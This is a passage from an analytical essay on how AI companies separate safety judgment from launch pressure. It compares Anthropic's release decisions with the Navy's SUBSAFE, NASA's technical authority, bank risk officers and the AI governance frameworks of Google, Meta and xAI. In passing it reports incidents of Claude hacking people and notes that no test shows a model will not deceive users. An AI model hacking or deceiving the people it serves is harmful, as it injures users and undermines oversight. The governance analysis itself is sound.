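By Nolan's account, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, which would be a gain of roughly $70 billion at a valuation of about $1 trillion. Amodei could not have counted on that, but it makes the delay hard to treat as a proven sacrifice. The staff transfers are stronger evidence of sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work for an indefinite period, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Without those people, it is harder for the company to make up for the delay by working faster.

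Other actions suggest commercial pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. They include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the February rewrite, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Calvin also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking people were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

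Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business, defended the rewrite as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He gave his own list of sacrifices the company had made, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Counting the items on each list would settle very little, because refusing to sell to Chinese companies, even if admirable, is not evidence of what Anthropic does when its own tests suggest that a model is not ready.

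### The race to the top

Amodei defends the whole approach with what he calls the "race to the top". He set it out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic's argument for developing AI starts from the claim that the danger of AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so a careful company that stayed out would leave the work to others, possibly including authoritarian states. People would also lose benefits such as new medicines, or wait longer for them. A careful company that takes part can invent safety methods that others copy and publish analyses that help the public oversee the industry.

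Competition spreads good practices. Amodei says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a company gets a few such messages, he says, it almost always becomes much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

Anthropic's strategy of influencing its rivals works best for a leading company, because rivals pay more attention to it. Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in this, since a leading company also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite the company's mistakes, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

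Some evidence supports him. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023, and Williams and Freund counted another 11 companies that had adopted similar ones by March 2026. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union then built on these frameworks. But companies can also copy each other in weakening their safety commitments, so Williams and Freund worried about what other companies would do after February.

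A more basic objection is that the same reasoning can justify almost any step. Suppose the safety officer thinks that releasing a model adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, but that keeping Anthropic at the front removes two by making other companies more careful. On those figures he should approve the release. The next model looks worse in testing and would add three points. But if AI is getting more dangerous, it also matters more that a careful company leads, so he may now think that staying at the front removes four, and he approves that release too. He has taken every test result into account, but bad results have raised his estimate of the benefit along with his estimate of the danger, and nobody can measure the benefit.

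Amodei could fairly answer that the race-to-the-top argument rules some things out. A careless leader teaches its rivals to be careless, and Anthropic has just delayed a model, which it would not have done if it always chose speed on this reasoning. The policy also commits it to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But if rivals are usually only a few months behind, Anthropic will rarely have that evidence. And if the argument can support both a six-week delay and a launch on schedule, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer must decide between them using their own sense of how much the lead is worth.

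### Training resumes in January

Anthropic's leaders would probably call themselves sincere whether or not they were, so it is more useful to check if their conclusions follow the evidence when it is inconvenient.

One way to check whether executives' posts affect their judgment is to have people with no shares and no launch date to meet make the same estimates from the same unredacted Risk Report. The trustees could do this, as could the outside evaluators to whom Anthropic has begun giving access similar to an employee's. Both they and the executives would put a figure on how much danger a model adds and another on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the front. If the executives' figure for the good rises every time a model tests badly, and the outsiders' figure does not, the executives' posts are probably affecting their judgment. If both groups' figures move together, the executives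 are more likely to be responding to the evidence.

The delayed training run offers a simpler test of whether Anthropic puts its safety judgment ahead of its schedule. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If the company writes down what would satisfy it before the work is finished, and then waits until March because an outside evaluator finds that standard unmet, it will have put safety first. If it relaxes the standard and starts in January, the schedule will have taken priority. Starting in January with the standard fully met would be good news, but it would not show which the company would have chosen if the two had conflicted.

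## Rules that separate the two duties or set conditions on combining them

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have wide discretion in weighing a safety problem against a launch date. The US Navy removed that discretion from its submarine programme managers in 1963, after it lost a submarine on which inspectors had tested only as many pipe joints as the schedule allowed.

### Three offices that can each stop a submarine

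The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. In the Navy's account, spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice probably blocked the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the ship up.

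Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The shipyard's position was much like that of the safety lead with her two odd results, but the shipyard's results were far worse.

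Within two months the Navy had created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It divides authority over each submarine among three offices:

- The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, and also for meeting the safety requirements.
- The technical authority consists of engineers whom the Navy has formally put in charge of particular subjects. They set the requirements and decide on any exceptions.
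- The safety and quality assurance office runs the programme and audits the work.

Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The programme manager therefore still holds both duties, but he cannot exempt himself from a requirement that threatens his schedule.

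SUBSAFE also keeps the burden of proof from shifting, as it did disastrously on the night before the Challenger launch. Builders must keep signed records of welds, materials and tests. Without those records, the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", and the submarine stays in port.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After 1963, it lost only one up to Sullivan's testimony in October 2003, USS Scorpion in 1968. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and the Navy thinks the programme would not have prevented her loss.

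This record is impressive but less conclusive than it looks, because many of the early losses were of much more primitive ships. The Navy lost three submarines between 1945 and 1963. One had a battery explosion and another collided with a warship, so only Thresher sank from the kind of flooding that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, about two would be expected in the next 40, and the chance of having none by luck would be roughly 11%. SUBSAFE very probably helped, but it introduced stricter materials, records and audits as well as the division of authority, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

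The programme did not prevent complacency either. In the mid-1980s, audits and a review by senior engineers showed that people had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements. Success had made the rules look stricter than necessary, a pattern similar to the one Diane Vaughan described. The safety office had become independent within the Navy's submarine directorate only in September 1985, and its audits helped the Navy discover the problem.

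Giving three offices the power to stop work makes unnecessary stops more likely. Suppose each office misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time and wrongly stops a safe submarine 10% of the time. If they judge independently, all three will miss a dangerous fault 0.8% of the time, but at least one will stop a safe submarine 27% of the time. If the offices share the same habits, as they seem to have done in the 1980s, all three will miss a fault more often than 0.8% of the time.

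The programme also needs enough experts to fill all three offices. Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had grown by only 300, and that he worried about its ability to oversee submarine work. AI companies would face the same shortage. They would also find it harder to write the requirements, because there is no agreed test showing that a model won't deceive its users, as there is a standard for inspecting a weld.

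### NASA's technical authority

NASA began studying the Navy's methods in 2002 and was still studying them when the shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged the wing during launch. Smaller pieces had done the same on earlier flights without causing a disaster.

NASA's managers could traditionally waive safety requirements on their own projects. In testimony published by SpaceRef, NASA's outside safety panel recommended giving that power to an independent safety organisation that did its own technical evaluations. The board that investigated the accident also wanted a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

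NASA now has separate lines of technical authority for engineering, safety and crew health. Their staff work alongside a project, but the project manager does not fund them. The manager still makes most decisions, and a technical authority who disagrees can appeal to higher levels of management, if necessary to NASA's administrator.

An early test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Neither objector appealed, and Discovery returned safely.

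The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right. But the technical authorities at the top of NASA had the influence of very senior advisers, and Griffin knew who objected and why when he decided. The officials who gave the final approval for Challenger, by contrast, had never heard of the Thiokol engineers' objections.

The accident record provides almost no evidence about whether the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without a loss, but it had lost two of its first 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a two-thirds chance of 22 safe flights even without the reform.

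### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power US warships, is a successful Navy organisation that does not separate the two duties. Its director must both deliver working reactors and keep them safe. According to *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), which came out of the Navy's exchange with NASA, the organisation has built safety so thoroughly into its ordinary work that it sees no need for a separate safety office.

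The Thresher accident shows why it can be useful to make one person responsible for both reactor safety and propulsion. The submarine's reactor shut down, which protects a reactor but left her without propulsion while she was flooding. An official responsible only for reactor safety might count a shutdown as a success, but the director also has to consider the crew's need for power.

Several conditions make the combined post at Naval Reactors less dangerous than it would be in most companies. The director serves an eight-year term, so he is likely to still be there when a rushed decision goes wrong, and he has little reason to please a boss for the sake of a quick promotion. Hyman Rickover, the first director, stayed for more than 30 years. Directors have long experience of nuclear engineering, own no shares that rise when a reactor is finished early, and do not compete for customers.

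They also cannot make critical decisions without the agreement of the programme manager and all the technical managers whose systems are involved. Staff have quick access to the director. Combining the duties at the top has therefore not removed the second opinion, whereas it did at Equitable Life.

The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. The Soviet navy had several fatal ones, so a clean record was not inevitable. But Naval Reactors is a single organisation with unusually stable technology, and its record can't show which of the conditions matters most.

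A founder in the top safety post at an AI company meets some of the conditions for combining the two duties. Jared Kaplan brought deep expertise and long service to the post at Anthropic, but he also had a large stake in a company that competes on speed. His position least resembles Naval Reactors on the points that would protect his judgment from commercial pressure.

### A legal ban on conflicting posts

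Many organisations in the European Union must have a data protection officer, who advises on privacy law and checks whether the organisation obeys it. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, nobody may instruct the officer on how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer may also have other duties, but the organisation must make sure these duties do not create a conflict of interests.

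The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what counts as such a conflict in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). A German company and its affiliates had appointed an employee as data protection officer in 2015. He also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents staff. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 9 February 2023, C-453/21, X-FAB*, the company later removed him as data protection officer because it thought the two positions conflicted.

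The court ruled that a conflict exists when the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because he would then have to check his own decisions. National courts must examine the officer's actual duties in each case. *Two hats many clashes*, a note on the judgment by the law firm Matheson, gives the common example of an officer who is also the chief operating officer or chief technology officer.

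The test is attractive because it depends on the decisions a person makes rather than their title. A similar rule for AI would bar a safety lead from also deciding what models a company trains and how. Mia Glaese's post as vice president of research and safety at OpenAI would probably fail. But someone responsible only for the launch date might pass, since she would not decide what the model was for or how to build it, so an AI rule would have to cover delivery duties as well.

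The court also ruled on job protection for data protection officers. German law lets a company remove one only for a serious reason, even if the removal has nothing to do with how the officer did the job. The court allowed this stricter protection, which is meant to protect independent officers, but only if it does not keep in office someone who has a conflict of interests or can no longer do the job independently.

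The regulation addresses the problem of self-review seen at Bristol. But it protects an adviser post, and management can still ignore the advice. The court's ruling interprets the law, so it is not evidence that organisations with independent officers have fewer privacy breaches.

### Protecting a bank's risk officer

Bank regulators want a chief risk officer to be both powerful and separate from the business. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, says in its 2015 governance principles that the officer should not be responsible for earning revenue or also serve as chief financial officer or chief operating officer. The officer should be able to reach the board or its risk committee without interference, and one of those bodies should approve the officer's appointment, removal and pay. A bank that removes its chief risk officer should disclose this publicly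 and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

Under EU law, a large bank cannot remove its head of risk without prior approval from the part of the board that supervises management. It must also pay control staff according to how well they do their own jobs, regardless of the results of the business they oversee.

Some banks have written similar rules for themselves. James Lam, a risk consultant, told Banking Dive that when he chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he sought a written rule that the chief executive would need the committee's approval to hire or fire the risk officer or change her pay. Such a rule might have protected Paul Moore at HBOS, but only if the directors had wanted to hear his warning.

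A rule about removing the risk officer is also useless if the post is empty. Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion in assets, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, while rising interest rates were reducing the value of its investments. It collapsed in March 2023. The vacancy probably made things worse, but it may have been more a symptom of the bank's attitude to risk than a cause of the collapse.

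Consultants disagree with the Navy about vetoes. Eric Holmquist, a former risk officer, told Banking Dive that people once thought risk officers had a veto but now think they "should lead by influence, not by authority". That fits Anette Mikes's account of risk managers who became influential over years of conversation. At Credit Suisse, however, months of discussion did not bring Archegos back within its limits.

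Banking rules also barely address a risk officer's next job. Banking Dive reports that more risk officers now see a path to becoming chief executive, as C.S. Venkatakrishnan did at Barclays. A bank benefits from a chief executive who understands risk, but a risk officer who hopes for that promotion has the same reason to please management as an internal auditor who expects to move into management.

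The Dodd-Frank study and the comparison of reporting lines covered too few risk officers to show whether such rules work. Regulators have adopted them mainly because they make sense and because so many banks failed without them.

### What AI laws require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to applying the bank model to AI companies. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to assign four kinds of responsibility:

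- overseeing how the company manages severe risks
- owning those risks, which includes managing them from day to day
- supporting and monitoring the people who own them
- assuring the board, or another independent body, that the process works

The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It should discourage excessive risk-taking through the incentives it sets and by giving the staff who assess risks enough independence. However, the chapter does not forbid a combined post. A research executive could own a risk and also manage the people who monitor it, as long as the company wrote down who did what. Writing this down would mostly reduce role ambiguity.

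California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company can choose how that governance is arranged. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of delaying a major model.

SB 53's whistleblower rules bar developers from punishing safety staff for telling the authorities or their superiors about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, give whoever made the report monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer accused in the report.

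A safety tester at Anthropic can therefore report a dangerous release even if the company's own policy allows it. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. It has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

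White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes a stronger requirement that Australia announced in November 2026. Developers would have to get third parties to evaluate their models, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. Australia has not yet said how it would choose evaluators or what would happen if one objected to a release.

### Three lines of defence

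In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a more detailed structure, adapted from a model that banks and many other companies use. The first line is the research and product teams, which are responsible for the risks they create. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

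Schuett later argued that frontier AI companies need an internal audit team that is independent of senior management. The team could tell directors whether the company's risk management works, and employees could bring their concerns to it. He acknowledged that there is little evidence on how effective such teams are, and that they might create a false sense of safety.

The third line, internal audit, is the most valuable part for an AI company. Jain's team at OpenAI and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic both help make the decisions that someone should later examine. An audit team could routinely trace what happened to past safety objections without having to decide whether the next model is safe.

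A separate risk department did not save Credit Suisse, and reporting to the audit committee did not reliably make the internal auditors in the experiments more candid. An AI company would probably need to recruit auditors who do not expect to move into its research organisation later.

### Sign-off at Google, Meta and xAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. This works poorly when a framework does not identify who makes the decision.

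Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may release a model that reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The section on governance is three sentences long and names no post. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of GovAI, criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

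Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a little more detail. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while a council of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company advises on the longer-term risks of AI. Outsiders still cannot tell whether a safety specialist on the forum could stop a launch alone or would share the decision with product managers, a difference that would greatly change the safety lead's job.

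Meta is much clearer about who is in charge, and it gives both duties to one executive. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April. Under the framework, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing models and reducing their risks. The same executive leads the development of Meta's models. A Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the safety work and reports to the Chief AI Officer, who also decides the director's resources.

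The framework is inconsistent about who gives final approval for a release. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the director to approve it, and a later one requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under both, the director has no veto, because the Chief AI Officer, who is her boss, can approve the release even if she asks for more time.

In what Meta calls its "Lines of Defense", the director who should challenge the model builders works for the executive who leads them, although a separate governance team periodically reviews the company's risk management and the board has oversight. Meta is also developing a channel for employees to report safety concerns, anonymously if they wish. According to the framework, all reports will ultimately go to the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so even a report that the Chief AI Officer ignored a danger would go to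 that officer. Bristol's anaesthetist had a similar problem. Meta's plan is better because the governance team also receives the reports, but the company should not send a report to anyone accused in it.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) assigns "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents. It allows xAI to release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but its rules for accepting a risk do not identify who makes that judgment. An owner may know a risk very well. If the owner is also one of the engineers building the model, though, the post needs an independent check.

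OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust are named bodies outside management with some power over releases. Google and Meta describe board oversight in more general terms, so it is harder to know when a director would hear about a disputed launch.

### A shared standards body

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* added that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had wanted the government to be involved, but the White House failed to agree on an executive order.

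Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the companies modelled the proposed body on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not yet worked out how it would enforce any of this.

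The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA, which most firms that sell securities to the public must join. An AI company could leave a purely voluntary body when a standard became expensive. Li (2026), in a Chinese report on the plan, writes that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be covered at first, so members would also be tempted to keep the standards light enough to compete with them.

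The people who run the body could have conflicts too. According to Li, the working group has considered Paul Christiano as a scientific adviser, although it is unclear whether anyone has approached him. He would bring rare expertise, but he would help set the standards for OpenAI, which he already oversees as a director of its nonprofit. The body would need a rule like the one in *X-FAB Dresden* to decide when he should step aside.

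Even so, a shared standard could help with a problem that no company can solve by reorganising itself. If all three companies had to complete the same six weeks of testing, the safety lead would no longer have to explain why her company was slower than its rivals. Certified auditors would also make it easier to find an outside reviewer. Today the companies mostly choose their own evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may see.

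### What each protection would cost

Companies can adopt these protections separately, and they deal with different failures.

| Protection | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | A boss with a launch date punishes or filters warnings | The expert sees less of the work, and the company needs more experts | Mixed: good results at a few banks, but inconsistent experiments on auditors |
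| Veto | Someone overrules a sound objection | Safe launches stop more often | Moderate: SUBSAFE's record, and lawyers' approval of executives' share trades |
| Protected term | The expert fears dismissal or hopes for promotion | It is hard to remove a bad or conflicted holder | Weak: mainly the example of Naval Reactors |
| Pay without equity | The expert gains personally from a launch | Good candidates may go to companies that offer shares | Moderate that heavy share pay does harm; little on whether removing it is enough |
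| Outside reviewer | Experts judge their own earlier decisions | Delay, confidentiality problems and less knowledge of the product | Weak to moderate: useful in individual cases, but reviewers also miss things |

The evidence for a veto concerns both holding the power and using it. Robert Lund effectively had a veto over the Challenger launch and gave it up in half an hour. SUBSAFE makes a veto harder to give up by requiring written evidence and a separate agreement from each office. An AI company could copy this by requiring its safety lead to sign a statement of which tests the model failed and why she accepts the failures. She could still rationalise her decision, but the signed statement would prevent anyone from changing the reasons later.

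Pay is the easiest of the five to fix. The usual objection is that safety experts would give up a great deal of money, but a company could avoid most of that loss by paying them the same amount in cash or in a broad fund of other companies' shares instead of its own shares. This would remove the experts' conflict of interest but leave much of their role conflict.

Outside reviewers also need to be independent. QinetiQ advised the Nimrod team and became complacent along with everyone else, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften their criticism. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has an outside party check each year whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. That check can establish that the right two people signed a Risk Report on time, but to judge whether they should have signed it, the reviewer would need to see the test results and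 be free to publish a disagreement.

A protected term is the only one of these safeguards that no frontier AI company is known to have given its safety lead. A guaranteed five-year term would let her refuse a launch without risking her job, which might be more useful to her than a formal veto. It would equally protect someone who approved every launch, so the board would have to choose the safety lead far more carefully, and should not leave the choice to the executive whose launches she would judge.
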